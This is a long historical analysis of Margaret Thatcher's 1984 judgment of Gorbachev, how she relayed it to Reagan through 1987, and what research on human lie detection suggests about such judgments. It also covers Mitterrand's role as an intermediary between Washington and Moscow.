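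Thatcher and Gorbachev also discussed how one government can judge another's sincerity. Gorbachev said the most fundamental question for Moscow was whether to trust the Americans. Thatcher assured him that Washington wanted better relations. He asked whether she based this on detailed knowledge of American policies or on a general political judgment, and she said it was a mixture. Anyone who receives an endorsement should ask the endorser this question. Thatcher herself vouched for Gorbachev in Washington six days later.

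Thatcher said that a "bald assertion of sincerity" was not enough and that one had to look at each country's record. The United States, she argued, had not used its early monopoly of nuclear weapons to threaten anyone, while the Soviet Union had marched into Afghanistan. Gorbachev disputed her claim about the United States. He said that published documents showed Washington had planned to destroy Soviet cities during those years, and that only the Soviet bomb had prevented it. Howe said he had heard both Reagan and Chernenko speak of their wish for peace, and felt that each was "speaking from the heart".

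Thatcher's standard was the better one, but it was hard to apply to Gorbachev, who had spent his years in Moscow running agriculture and had almost no record in foreign affairs. So she judged him largely by his manner. She recalled that if she had paid attention only to what he said, she would have thought him an ordinary Communist. But he smiled, laughed, used his hands, followed an argument through and never read from a prepared brief. "His line was no different from what I would have expected," she wrote. "His style was." She came to believe that his style expressed his real personality, and found that she liked him.

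### What Gorbachev wanted from the visit

The best Soviet account of the visit is in *Political and Personal* by Andrei Grachev, who worked in the Communist Party's International Department and later became Gorbachev's spokesman. He relies heavily on the memoirs and diary of Anatoly Chernyaev, who was the department's deputy head at the time of the visit and later Gorbachev's chief foreign policy adviser.

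Gorbachev telephoned Chernyaev at the end of September 1984 to talk about a possible trip to Britain. Chernyaev, who wrote in his diary that Gorbachev had "big plans," urged him to use the trip to soften the anti-American line that Gromyko had imposed on Soviet diplomacy. Gorbachev was thinking more about politics at home. He wanted to begin breaking Gromyko's monopoly on foreign policy and to tell the West that a new generation of Soviet leaders would be willing to end the confrontation.

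Gromyko understood at least part of this. He objected to his deputy joining the delegation, and he reprimanded the Soviet ambassador in Washington for reporting how much attention Americans were paying to an "average parliamentary delegation". Gorbachev brought no concrete proposals to Thatcher because, in Grachev's view, he had no authority to make any and was probably not ready to.

Grachev thinks the message was genuine. Gorbachev wanted to raise Soviet living standards and saw no way to do it without reducing the burden of military spending. A sincere leader would have had that reason to seek agreements, but so would one who wanted a few years' rest before resuming the competition. Either kind of leader would also have wanted to impress Thatcher, since a success in London would strengthen his claim to succeed Chernenko. Britain had something to gain too. Gorbachev told her that trade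 between the two countries could grow by 40 or 50 per cent in quite a short time, and mentioned gas turbines and chemical plants.

Thatcher appears to have been the first major Western leader to question Gorbachev at length once he had become a likely successor. Grachev, like many others, calls her the only one to have met him before he took power, but Trudeau, whose country belonged to the Group of Seven leading industrial democracies, had talked with him in 1983. According to French recollections, Mitterrand also exchanged a few words with him at a Kremlin dinner during his state visit to Moscow in June 1984.

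### What "do business" covered

John Cole interviewed Thatcher for the BBC the next day (transcript in Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media, *Margaret Thatcher Interview, "We Can Do Business Together"*). Her famous line came near the beginning, when Cole asked whether the meeting had made her more optimistic about détente and world peace. "I am cautiously optimistic," she said. "I like Mr. Gorbachev. We can do business together." She added that each of them firmly believed in their own political system and that "we are never going to change one another". She said they could do business because both countries wanted to avoid war, and because trade and other contacts might build enough confidence for the disarmament talks to succeed.

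Cole then asked whether she had found Gorbachev flexible and, in Soviet terms, liberal. She said he had been ready for a full and detailed discussion and had not kept to prepared statements, but she did not call him liberal. She added that she had also had "a genuine discussion" with Chernenko and had got on very well with him.

Thatcher's praise of Chernenko is a reason to be careful with the interview as evidence. She said much the same about an ailing member of the old guard, so her public words did little to distinguish Gorbachev from him. She was also still hosting Gorbachev in Britain, and they had agreed to tell the press that their talks had been friendly and constructive. Later in the interview she said she was confident that China would honour the Hong Kong agreement she was about to sign. A prime minister in the middle of such diplomacy could hardly have said anything else. Her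 private remarks to Reagan at Camp David are better evidence of what she thought.

Thatcher's stated verdict was fairly narrow. She vouched for Gorbachev's openness to argument and his seriousness about the coming talks. She did not say he meant to liberalise the Soviet Union, and she could not endorse an arms offer because he had not made one. When Cole asked about a summit between Reagan and Chernenko, she advised against hurrying.

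Her later conduct supports this narrow reading. In Moscow in March 1987, according to Soviet transcripts published in *The Kremlin's secret Margaret Thatcher files* (Stroilov, 2013), she told Gorbachev that communist foreign policy still aimed at "world domination". She cited Afghanistan, Angola and Nicaragua, and said it was natural to be suspicious of a system that restricted its own people's freedom. Brown thinks that just before the trip she was still unsure whether to believe the experts who expected far-reaching reform or those who doubted it. She came home convinced that Gorbachev was serious about reform, but that was more than two years after she had said she could do business with him.

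### Whether a long lunch can reveal sincerity

Hall and Yarhi-Milo (2012) argue in *The Personal Touch* that leaders treat their impressions from meeting a rival as credible evidence of his sincerity, alongside the costly signals that most theorists emphasise. Their main cases are Reagan's view of Soviet intentions in the late 1980s and Neville Chamberlain's view of Germany in the late 1930s. They add the 1961 Vienna summit between John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev to show that impressions can also be unfavourable. Yarhi-Milo has found that leaders who rely on such meetings often ignore their own experts, as Princeton Alumni Weekly reports, but Thatcher consulted hers before meeting Gorbachev.

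A leader can badly misjudge another in person, as the British prime minister Chamberlain misjudged Hitler. Before they met in September 1938, Chamberlain had described Hitler to one of his sisters as "half-mad", according to The Montreal Review. At their first meeting, Hitler told him that he wanted only the Sudetenland, the German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Chamberlain wrote to his sister afterwards, in a letter quoted by Scroll.in, that he had seen "hardness and ruthlessness" in Hitler's face but had the impression of a man who "could be relied upon when he had given his word". Hitler broke his assurance about the Sudetenland six months later by occupying Prague.

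Like Chamberlain with Hitler, Thatcher set aside unwelcome evidence in favour of her impression of Gorbachev. But Chamberlain let his trust in a particular promise guide his policy towards Czechoslovakia, while Thatcher accepted no promise from Gorbachev and gave up nothing on his word. If she had been wrong about him, the immediate result would have been some wasted negotiations.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents, covering 24,483 people who had tried to tell truths from lies without special training or equipment. On average they were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of the truths and 47 per cent of the lies.

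In these experiments, people who were talking to the speaker were more inclined to believe him than onlookers were, but no better at telling whether he was lying. Police officers, judges and others with professional experience of liars did no better than anyone else. People who could only watch a silent video did worse than those who read a transcript. At Chequers, Thatcher had to follow Gorbachev's words through an interpreter, and several of the things that impressed her, such as his smile and his gestures, were visual cues, the kind that helped people least.

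In the previous section's worked example, a president begins with a 0.2 probability that a rival is sincere. In Bond and DePaulo's more exact figures, the average judge believed truthful speakers 61.3 per cent of the time and liars 52.5 per cent. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.17, which would raise the president's estimate only to 0.23, the same effect the dovish ally had in the example.

A hawk is harder to convince, but this makes her endorsement less informative than one might expect. Bond and DePaulo also found that truths and lies appear 0.24 standard deviations apart to the average judge. Suppose a hawk with this ordinary ability is strict enough to endorse only 10 per cent of insincere rivals. If impressions follow a bell curve, as is usually assumed, she will endorse only about 15 per cent of sincere ones. Her likelihood ratio is then about 1.5, and the president's estimate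 rises to 0.27. The original example reached 0.6 by assuming that the hawk endorsed 60 per cent of sincere rivals and only 10 per cent of insincere ones, which amounts to 75 per cent accuracy. The best individual scores in a later study by Bond and DePaulo were at about that level, and Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that guessing alone could have produced them. A hawk's endorsement can be as informative as the example supposed only if she has more to go on than the rival's demeanour.

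Unlike Thatcher at Chequers, the judges in these experiments typically heard a stranger speak for 52 seconds, and they could not check anything or come back to a subject an hour later. Some previous exposure to a speaker raised accuracy only from about 52 to 56 per cent. In most of the experiments half the statements were lies, which is probably not true of ordinary conversation. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) re-examines Bond and DePaulo's data in light of this, starting from the theory that people assume honesty unless something makes them suspicious. Predicting what a politician will do with an office he does not yet hold also seems, if anything, harder than telling whether a student is lying about a past event.

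In *The Force of Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, the political scientist Marcus Holmes (2013) objects to theorists who dismiss face-to-face meetings as "cheap talk." He argues that the brain has systems for reading other people's intentions, and that these work best in person. He relies partly on mirror neurons, cells that are active both when someone performs an action and when they see another person perform it. On this view, a leader can learn something from a meeting even when the other side has reason to deceive.

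The neuroscience is contested. *Mirror Neurons and Social Cognition* argues that mirror neurons play only a "fairly minimal" role in how people understand one another. Even if Holmes is right about them, recognising what someone is doing or feeling at the moment is very different from knowing whether he will honour a treaty. Holmes also has to account for Chamberlain. His later book, *Face-to-Face Diplomacy*, separates Chamberlain's private intuitions about Hitler from his public declarations. The distinction is sensible, since a leader may defend a counterpart in public while doubting him, but Chamberlain also expressed trust in Hitler in his private letter to his sister.

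Meetings may also create a bond between leaders, which is not the same as judging each other accurately. *Social bonding in diplomacy* (Holmes and Wheeler, 2019) examines why some leaders form such bonds and others do not. A bond can make later negotiations easier, but a witness who has come to like the person she is judging may be slower to notice signs of bad faith.

Bond and DePaulo point out that outside the laboratory, people seldom catch a lie by watching the liar. They usually discover it days or months later, through physical evidence or from somebody else. Gorbachev's actions in office would therefore be much better evidence of his intentions than anything he said at Chequers.

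Thatcher could, however, observe Gorbachev's openness to argument directly. An official who depended on his brief could not have kept up an unscripted argument for an afternoon, however much he wanted to seem flexible. Trudeau had noticed the same readiness to argue a year and a half earlier, when Gorbachev had less reason to perform for a Western audience. Thatcher therefore had good grounds for saying that one could negotiate with him, though his openness and agility in argument did not show that he was sincere.

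## How Thatcher carried her judgment to Reagan and messages back to Moscow

After Gorbachev's visit, Thatcher flew to Beijing to sign the Hong Kong agreement and then to Washington. Her biographer, Charles Moore, told The Moscow Times (2015) that describing Gorbachev to Reagan was one of her two main reasons for going to Camp David. She also carried a message from Deng Xiaoping. According to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, he hoped that China and the United States would cooperate over Taiwan in Reagan's second term.

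Both governments kept notes of the talks on 22 December 1984. The American record is in Thatcher's online archive, and the British one, *Record of a Meeting Between the Prime Minister and President Reagan* (1984), is in the National Security Archive.

### The private meeting

Thatcher and Reagan first talked with only two note-takers present, Powell and Peter Sommer of the National Security Council staff. The conversation lasted half an hour according to the American record and 45 minutes according to the British one. When Reagan asked about Gorbachev, Thatcher said he was an unusual Russian, charming, less constrained than other Soviet leaders and able to debate without prepared statements. According to the American record, she added that she often told herself, "the more charming the adversary, the more dangerous".

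Her evidence came mostly from the argument at lunch. She thought Gromyko would have called emigration an internal matter and refused to discuss it. Gorbachev let her talk about it, although he would not debate it. She told Reagan that Gorbachev's emigration figures conflicted with what British Jewish groups had told her. She believed he favoured economic reform, but when she asked how a Soviet factory decided how much to produce, he answered, "we tell them". Reagan therefore heard some of the evidence against Gorbachev along with the praise.

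A few details changed on the way. Both records give Gorbachev's figure for successful emigration requests as 89 per cent, but accounts of the lunch give 80 per cent. In the American record, Gorbachev had said that Soviet money for the miners "has nothing to do with us", while in the British one he had said much the same about Communists in British trade unions. These slips did no harm, but they show how easily a message can change in six days, even when a well-prepared witness carries it.

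Reagan responded mainly by comparing her conversation with Gorbachev to his own with Gromyko in September. He was "simply amazed" at how closely her remarks matched his. Neither record shows him asking how sure she was of her judgment, or what Gorbachev might do if he came to power. When she reported that the Soviets would bring serious proposals to Geneva, he replied, "we hope so". He told her twice that he feared Moscow wanted the talks for propaganda.

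### Vouching for Reagan

Much of Thatcher's report covered what she had argued at Chequers. According to the British record, she said her main task had been to persuade Gorbachev that the United States sincerely wanted arms reductions. She had told him that Reagan was an honourable man and, as evidence, described a handwritten letter that Reagan sent to Leonid Brezhnev soon after taking office. Reagan had put his heart and soul into it, she said, and after months of silence had received a typed, formal reply. Gorbachev did not seem to know about the letter and did not react.

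By Kydd's reasoning, Gorbachev had little reason to be impressed by Thatcher's opinion of Reagan, because such a close friend would have praised Reagan whether or not he was sincere. The letter was better evidence because Gorbachev could look for it in the Soviet files.

At Chequers Thatcher had dismissed Reagan's hopes for SDI as "not a viable dream". When she described this conversation to him at Camp David, she said she had defended the research programme and warned Gorbachev not to try to divide the allies. She appears to have left out her disagreement with Reagan, since neither record has her admitting that she had told Gorbachev about it. An intermediary who reports on her own conduct has an obvious reason to make it look loyal.

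### The paper that Powell handed over

During the private meeting, Powell gave Sommer a two-page paper in which Thatcher set out her impressions. Sommer sent it to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, two days later. In *The President's Meeting with Mrs. Thatcher* (Sommer, 1984), he explained that the paper was more specific than what she had told Reagan, and that Powell had asked him not to circulate it widely within the American government.

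Sommer's *Memorandum From Peter Sommer of the National Security Council Staff* contains the full text, in which Thatcher told the Americans that she had found Gorbachev "a man one could do business with". Neither record of the day's talks includes the phrase, though she had already used a version of it on the BBC. She wrote that she rather liked him and that he was ready to listen and make up his own mind, but she had no doubt that he was "completely loyal to the Soviet system".

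She also told Reagan she suspected that in some ways Gorbachev was using her "as a stalking horse for you". He had questioned her closely about American motives, and she thought he wanted a first-hand impression of Reagan and his colleagues. He had also been looking for differences between the allies that Moscow might exploit. This was useful to Reagan because he learned what Gorbachev had wanted from her.

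Thatcher's "over-riding impression" was that the Russians genuinely feared the cost of keeping up with another American advance in technology. She concluded that they would negotiate seriously if they believed Reagan was committed to reductions. Her argument rested on Soviet interests, so Reagan didn't have to trust Gorbachev's character to accept it. He could also test it by showing that he was committed to reductions and seeing what Moscow offered.

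It is unclear how widely the paper circulated. Sommer sent copies of his memorandum to Jack Matlock and Ronald Lehman, another member of the staff. McFarlane ticked neither "approve" nor "disapprove", so the document does not show whether he read the paper or passed it to Reagan. Powell's request reduced the risk of a leak but also made the paper less likely to reach the sceptics at the Pentagon and the CIA. Shultz received a separate report from Howe, who had held his own talks with Gorbachev on 17 December.

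### The argument over SDI

At 11:20 Reagan and Thatcher joined a larger group that included Shultz, McFarlane and the vice-president, George Bush. Thatcher briefly told them that basic Soviet policy had not changed but that Gorbachev was willing and able to debate it. They then mostly discussed SDI until lunch, a subject Thatcher recalled had "dominated" her talks that day.

Thatcher supported research into missile defence but had serious doubts about deploying it. Deployment would mean renegotiating both the ABM Treaty and the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. She feared that Moscow would build more missiles to overwhelm the defences, and that each side would be tempted to destroy the other's system before it was complete. She said that even a shield that stopped 95 per cent of an attack would leave more than 60 million people dead. Shultz replied that an imperfect shield could still deter an attack,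 because Moscow would not know how many of its missiles would get through. McFarlane thought a partial defence might cost less to build than it would cost the Soviet Union to defeat.

Thatcher used what she had heard from Gorbachev to support her case. He had asked her to "tell your friend President Reagan not to go ahead with space weapons", and warned that Moscow would respond with its own defences or, more probably, with new offensive weapons. Because this Soviet message suited British policy, the Americans had reason to discount it more than her account of Gorbachev's manner.

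Thatcher and Reagan agreed that the Russians feared the cost of competing, but they drew opposite conclusions about whether to add to that fear. Reagan thought the strain might persuade Moscow to join the United States in replacing missiles with defences.

By the end of lunch, Thatcher and Reagan had agreed on four points that she could announce. The West sought balance, not superiority. Deployment of SDI would have to be negotiated because of existing treaties. The aim was to strengthen deterrence, and the talks with Moscow should seek security with fewer offensive weapons on both sides. Thatcher later learned that Shultz thought she had won too great a concession. At her press conference that day, she put East-West relations and arms control first, then added that she had briefed Reagan on Gorbachev (Thatcher, 1984, *Press Conference Given by the Prime Minister*).

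### From Gorbachev's accession to Reykjavik

Thatcher saw Gorbachev again in March 1985, at Chernenko's funeral, and their meeting ran far over its scheduled time. According to Brown, she praised his trip the previous December as "one of the most successful ever". A Foreign Office official who read the note of the meeting remarked that she seemed to go "uncharacteristically weak at the knees" when she talked to him.

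On 28 October 1985, about three weeks before his first summit with Gorbachev, Reagan also asked Thatcher to support a public NATO statement about Soviet cheating on arms control agreements (Reagan, 1985, *President Reagan Discusses Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements*). He listed six agreements that his government believed Moscow had violated, including the ABM Treaty and the convention banning biological weapons, and a seventh that it believed Moscow had probably violated. NATO's defence ministers were meeting the next day.

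In the letter, Reagan asked Thatcher to endorse an American finding about Soviet conduct, much of it from before Gorbachev took power. He did not ask for her opinion of Gorbachev. He also argued that allied agreement on the violations would help to correct them and improve the prospects for the Geneva talks. He evidently saw no contradiction between negotiating with Gorbachev and asking Gorbachev's most prominent endorser to help accuse the Soviet Union of breaking its commitments.

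The Reykjavik summit of October 1986 turned Thatcher's attention from Gorbachev's character to Reagan's policy. She was horrified that the two men had nearly agreed to abolish nuclear weapons. She returned to Camp David in November and persuaded Reagan to endorse a more limited programme: an INF agreement, a 50 per cent cut in long-range nuclear weapons and a ban on chemical weapons. They also reaffirmed that NATO needed nuclear deterrence. In July 1987 Rozanne Ridgway, the State Department official responsible for Europe, warned Shultz in *Your Meeting with Prime Minister Thatcher* (1987) to prepare for Thatcher to check that Washington was still keeping to these priorities.

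### Moscow in March 1987

Thatcher had a personal interest in the success of her visit to Moscow. An election was approaching, and the trip helped launch her campaign, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Release of MT's private files for 1987*. The British ambassador, Bryan Cartledge, advised her not to suggest in her speeches that she had "spotted a winner" in 1984, partly because Gorbachev might still turn out to be a loser. Afterward, she wrote to Cartledge that she still had "unanswered questions" about why Gorbachev had been so determined to make the visit a success.

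Thatcher's advisers were divided. At a second Chequers seminar, in February, most of the academic specialists on the Soviet Union thought that serious reform had begun. Powell's summary was closer to the sceptics' view. He reported broad agreement that in 20 years the Soviet system might at best resemble Yugoslavia's, but Brown, who was there, writes that most of the specialists did not think so. Powell admitted that his account might be too negative.

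Thatcher wrote to Reagan on 1 April, just after she came home. Her letter is in *Important History Pre-1987*, a folder of White House papers at the Reagan Library. She had talked with Gorbachev for about twelve hours and found him "very firmly in the saddle". He spoke of his reforms with "almost messianic fervour", but she found some of his ideas simplistic and doubted that he was ready for fundamental change. She wrote that the talks had removed any doubt she might have had that he truly believed in communism. She still thought the West should encourage him, especially in his efforts to create a more open society.

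Thatcher reported that Gorbachev seemed "genuinely anxious" for an INF agreement that he could present as an achievement. He had said he was willing to destroy two types of shorter-range missile in front of television cameras. She saw a "pretty reasonable prospect" of an acceptable agreement by the end of the year. But he refused to compromise on the link between SDI and cuts in long-range weapons, and she found little sign of new thinking on Afghanistan.

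Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty on 8 December, as Thatcher had thought they might. Before the year was out, Gorbachev told her that he had taken the political decision to withdraw from Afghanistan. Her doubts about fundamental reform proved too pessimistic, since according to Brown, Gorbachev had concluded by 1988 that the Soviet system needed to be transformed. Where Thatcher was wrong in this letter, she mostly promised Reagan too little, whereas someone charmed by Gorbachev would probably have promised too much.

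### How the White House read her

Before Thatcher arrived in Washington on 16 July 1987, Frank Carlucci, by then national security adviser, sent Reagan a two-page assessment of her views. Fritz Ermarth of the National Security Council staff had prepared it. The paper is undated, but Ermarth wrote that she was coming "next week", so he must have written it between about 6 and 12 July.

In *Mrs Thatcher's View of Gorbachev*, Carlucci called her opinion "somewhat paradoxical". She thought Gorbachev sincerely wanted to revive Soviet society through reform, and that the West should encourage him. She also considered him a skilful and even dangerous challenger, a convinced communist who was ignorant about the West and naive about his own system. The two opinions are compatible, because a sincere reformer who made the Soviet Union richer and more efficient could also make it a stronger rival.

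The paper told Reagan that Thatcher's favourable views of Gorbachev were "no cause for quarrel", but it gave him reasons to discount them. It argued that she held them partly for domestic political reasons and partly because Gorbachev had impressed her personally. By calling him a true reformer before he had earned the description, she was helping to make him a "media darling" in Europe. In its view, he had produced only words, plans and general decrees except in culture and the media, and even the new freedoms there were reversible. Carlucci advised against making concessions to help Gorbachev unless they served American interests.

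Some of the president's staff may have been more hostile than this. In unsigned notes in the same folder, someone predicted that Gorbachev's reforms would produce a more efficient country, still hostile to the West and "possibly more aggressive". The writer's answer to whether that would be good for the United States was "Absolutely not!" Evidence that Gorbachev was sincere about reform would not have reassured an official who thought this, because he feared that the reform would succeed.

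The State Department expected to hear more about Gorbachev from Thatcher. Ridgway (1987), in *Visit of Prime Minister Thatcher*, told Shultz that Thatcher would offer advice on dealing with him, particularly at a summit. Thatcher's staff were at least as concerned about the Americans. Reagan was recovering from the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran, and according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, Powell briefed her to restrain any "erratic" American initiatives and "at least to disguise the weakness of US leadership".

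In September she gave a surprisingly harsh speech about Gorbachev to conservative party leaders in Berlin. She expected little change in Soviet foreign policy and suggested that reform might help Moscow pursue its traditional aims "more efficiently". The Foreign Office had pointed out that the draft did not fit well with what she had said in Moscow. The Foundation thinks her doubts were real, but that she may also have been repairing her reputation for toughness. She took a middle position with a foreign ambassador that year, saying that she supported the reforms but would judge Gorbachev by results, and that Soviet foreign policy had not yet changed significantly (FCO, *Relations between Hong Kong and China*, 1987).

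### Brize Norton and the last year of Reagan's presidency

On 7 December 1987 Gorbachev stopped at Brize Norton, a Royal Air Force base in Oxfordshire, on his way to sign the INF Treaty in Washington. Brown describes the meeting from the Soviet transcript. Gorbachev told Thatcher that the Soviet Union had still not moved beyond Stalin's system of administration and that even the Politburo was divided. She replied that her Cabinet was divided too, and compared his reforms with her own. They first disagreed two-thirds of the way through, over nuclear weapons. She insisted that the bomb had kept the peace in Europe for more than forty years, and he asked when Britain would be ready to join in disarmament.

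Before Gorbachev left, Thatcher asked him to let her know how his talks with Reagan went. He promised he would, and said she could then compare his account with what her American friends told her. In the White House's *Recommended Telephone Call* (1987), Reagan's staff advised him to telephone her on 11 December, thank her for consulting with him before the summit, and summarise the results. She could therefore check each side's version against the other's, which is an advantage for an intermediary.

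But Reagan and Gorbachev now needed an intermediary much less. They had met three times, and their foreign ministers met regularly. The Foundation reports that Gorbachev resented any hint that the British saw themselves as brokers, and that he blamed Thatcher as much as anyone for the failure at Reykjavik. Rodric Braithwaite, who became British ambassador in Moscow in 1988, judged her role in East-West relations "significant but limited" in *Gorbachev and Thatcher*. He thought she had helped to reopen communications, but that the American president and the German chancellor had conducted the serious negotiations.

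### Endorsing Gorbachev while opposing his plan

Thatcher could believe that Gorbachev sincerely wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and still think it a terrible idea. His sincerity made the plan more alarming, because Reagan shared the goal and the two might agree to it. In her letter of April 1987, she told Reagan that Gorbachev's aim was "patently the denuclearisation of Europe" and that she would never accept it.

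Her objection was partly military. According to a paper that Reagan's staff prepared for her July visit, the Warsaw Pact had 50,000 tanks in Europe and NATO had 20,000. She feared that without nuclear weapons in Europe, the Soviet Union could use this advantage to attack or intimidate the allies. She opposed any negotiated cut in missiles with ranges below 500 kilometres, and wanted more American bombers and sea-launched cruise missiles assigned to Europe to make up for the INF Treaty.

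These views gave Reagan a reason to believe her when she praised Gorbachev. If she persuaded him to trust Gorbachev too much, he might give away weapons that she considered essential to Britain's safety. She resembled the sceptical adviser in Letterie and Swank's model, whose recommendations are persuasive because the adviser rejects so many projects. The best example is from April, when she told Reagan that Gorbachev really wanted an INF agreement and would probably accept one that met Western requirements. Yet the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty 1987 2019* (2019) describes her as the most doubtful NATO leader that June about "double zero", the proposal to eliminate shorter-range missiles as well as longer-range ones.

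The argument has limits, because Thatcher could oppose abolition and still favor dialogue. A successful relationship with Gorbachev helped her with British voters. It also made her more important in Washington, and her friendship with Reagan made her more important in Moscow. She would have lost much of this influence by reporting that Gorbachev was not worth talking to. Her endorsement was therefore most credible when it supported agreements she disliked, and less credible when she recommended more meetings.

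Her attachment to nuclear weapons also made her less persuasive when she warned Reagan about disarmament. His staff expected her to make the case forcefully and advised him in advance that her concerns were "unfounded".

### Cradock's charge and Brown's reply

The sharpest criticism of Thatcher's role came from Percy Cradock, her foreign policy adviser from 1984. After her 1987 visit to Moscow, he found it harder to discuss Gorbachev with her objectively. He thought she had used her "formidable powers of self-identification and advocacy" on Gorbachev's behalf and had become "dangerously attached" to him as a domestic reformer. In a passage that Brown quotes, Cradock called her a conduit who promoted Gorbachev in Washington and acted as "an agent of influence in both directions". Intelligence officers use that term for someone who uses their position to advance another government's interests.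 Cradock knew how damaging it sounded because he also chaired the committee that assessed British intelligence.

Brown calls these fears misplaced. He argues that if the West had remained hostile, Gorbachev could not have liberalised the Soviet system as far as he did, or declared in 1988 that every country could choose its own system. In the magazine The American, he adds that if tension had not fallen greatly, Gorbachev's opponents would have removed him in 1989 rather than let Eastern Europe go. He prefers Howe's view that Thatcher's case for dialogue with Moscow might prove her greatest achievement in foreign affairs.

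Brown's reply shows that encouraging Gorbachev had good results, if his account of Soviet politics is right. It doesn't answer Cradock's complaint that Thatcher had stopped judging Gorbachev objectively, since she could have been biased and still right about him. Both men also had a stake in the dispute. Brown had recommended Gorbachev to her in 1983 and was among the enthusiasts at the 1987 seminar, while Cradock had expected no far-reaching change.

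The documents from 1984 to 1987 do not support the strongest version of Cradock's charge. Thatcher told Reagan that Gorbachev was loyal to the Soviet system, was looking for ways to divide the allies and wanted to remove nuclear weapons from Europe. Someone who was only promoting him would have left out much of this. Her influence in Moscow also came partly from her criticism. According to Brown, Gorbachev repeated her complaints about past Soviet behaviour to the Politburo and told members to think about them.

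Cradock's description fits her better from 1988. That September, over tea at Downing Street, she told Braithwaite that if the Democrat Michael Dukakis won the American election, Gorbachev would be her "only friend left". Brown himself writes that by 1989 she was more favourable to Gorbachev than the Foreign Office, which she had once scorned as soft. Her praise was now weaker evidence because it was easier to predict. This mattered little to Reagan, who by then had met Gorbachev four times and could judge for himself, but Bush took office in January 1989 with doubts about Gorbachev.

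## Mitterrand's mediation and West Germany's divided testimony

Thatcher was the best-known ally to explain Gorbachev to Washington, but not the only one. Mitterrand advised Reagan on how to handle Moscow in 1984 and received Gorbachev in Paris in 1985. In July 1986 he met Reagan in New York three days before he met Gorbachev in the Kremlin. West German leaders disagreed about Gorbachev. In October 1986 Kohl mentioned him alongside Joseph Goebbels, Hitler's propaganda minister, and three months later Genscher urged the West to take Gorbachev at his word.

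### Why Washington listened to a French socialist

Mitterrand's stand on the missiles kept Washington from dismissing him as a judge of Soviet leaders, even though his government included Communists until 1984. Wenkel's *Resuming European Détente and European Integration* draws on French archives to show how unreservedly he backed NATO's 1979 decision. His diplomatic adviser, Hubert Védrine, called this support the "founding act" of his foreign and security policy. In January 1983 Mitterrand went to the Bundestag, the West German parliament, to support Bonn over the missiles. The speech embarrassed the West German Social Democrats, fellow socialists who were turning against deployment, so giving it involved some sacrifice. Bush later complimented him on it. A new French president would normally have visited Moscow soon after taking office, but Mitterrand waited until the first Pershing II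 missiles had reached West Germany.

Mitterrand's diplomats had thought about the danger of vouching for Moscow too readily. In May 1981, four days after his election, the foreign ministry's planning staff reviewed what France had achieved by supporting détente in the 1970s. In a memo that Wenkel quotes, they concluded that France had given "external credibility" to the idea that the Soviet Union was a power like any other, while Moscow armed itself and expanded in the Third World. They also accused France of encouraging "moral disarmament" among its allies. Moscow had been able to count on French goodwill even after it invaded Afghanistan, so the other allies could learn very little about Soviet intentions from that goodwill.

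By early 1984 Mitterrand wanted the superpowers to talk again. He told Reagan on 22 March that the Soviets wanted to negotiate the substance with Washington but that it was "more convenient for them to start with France". He advised Reagan to concede nothing but to prepare himself psychologically for the day when Moscow was ready, and to pay attention to gestures because the Soviets cared about their dignity. Reagan wrote in his diary that Mitterrand's views were "most informative & confirmed some thoughts I've been having". Nine months later he was similarly pleased to hear Thatcher express an opinion he already held.

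Mitterrand had his own reasons for wanting talks. Wenkel explains that the confrontation between the superpowers had left France less room to act in Eastern Europe. In June 1984 Mitterrand told Henry Kissinger, the former American secretary of state, that no other country in Western Europe could hold a meaningful dialogue with the Russians. If he believed this, he would have recommended dialogue whoever ruled in Moscow.

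### Gorbachev in Paris, October 1985

Gorbachev chose Paris for his first visit to a Western capital as Soviet leader, a few weeks before the Geneva summit. Mitterrand gave him advice too.

Since taking office, Gorbachev had repeated the old Soviet demand that the arms talks take account of French and British nuclear weapons. In Paris he also proposed direct talks with the two countries about their forces. Mitterrand refused to negotiate but was willing to exchange views on armaments in general, and the British gave much the same answer. Mitterrand had told the Soviet ambassador in 1983 that the French force was "our ultimate means of honor and defence", and complained that Soviet analysts understood him no better than if he had been speaking Assyrian.

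The Soviet request made some sense, since French missiles could destroy Soviet cities whatever Washington agreed to. But separate talks would have drawn France and Britain away from the United States on the subject that mattered most to the alliance. At Reykjavik a year later, Gorbachev dropped his demand that French and British missiles count in an INF agreement, which was better evidence that he wanted an agreement than anything he said in Paris.

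Védrine thought from the beginning that France should help Gorbachev carry out his reforms. Mitterrand still had doubts after the visit, and according to Wenkel, he was not completely convinced of Gorbachev's honest intentions until after they met again in July 1986. His doubts are a good sign in a witness, because he had them even though he had talked with Gorbachev at length and stood to gain from better relations.

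### New York and Moscow, July 1986

Mitterrand had less power at home by then. The right had won the parliamentary elections of March 1986, and he had to share control of foreign policy with a conservative prime minister, Jacques Chirac.

On 4 July Mitterrand joined Reagan in New York for the centenary of the Statue of Liberty. Before their lunch on Governors Island, reporters asked whether Reagan would send Gorbachev a message through Mitterrand. "I don't think that would be appropriate to impose on him," Reagan replied, according to the transcript at the Reagan Library (1986). When they asked what he would like Mitterrand to tell Gorbachev, he said only that each leader had his own relationships. Reagan had not yet answered a letter from Gorbachev, and when a reporter asked whether he would settle the differences between Shultz and Weinberger over the reply, he called them his right hand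 and his left.

The denial was probably true in a narrow sense. Reagan's advisers could not agree on what to tell Gorbachev, so he had no agreed message to send. Mitterrand would also have lost standing in Moscow if he had arrived as an American courier, and Time reported that he too disavowed any formal role as a messenger. But he clearly hoped to bring a summit closer, and he knew where Reagan stood. In talking points that White House staff wrote for him later that month, Reagan recalls telling Mitterrand that the United States was ready for deep, verifiable cuts but would not link them to French and British weapons. Mitterrand could pass this position on without carrying a formal message.

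Gorbachev used the visit to court Mitterrand. In a toast reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Presses Mitterrand on Talks*, he urged Europe to speak "more definitely and confidently on its own behalf". He blamed Washington for vetoing an agreement on East-West human contacts at a conference in Bern that May, and recalled Charles de Gaulle's visit to Moscow twenty years earlier. Mitterrand answered that it was time for Europeans to become "masters of their own destiny". A sceptic in Washington could have concluded that Gorbachev was trying to divide the Western allies, with Mitterrand's willing help.

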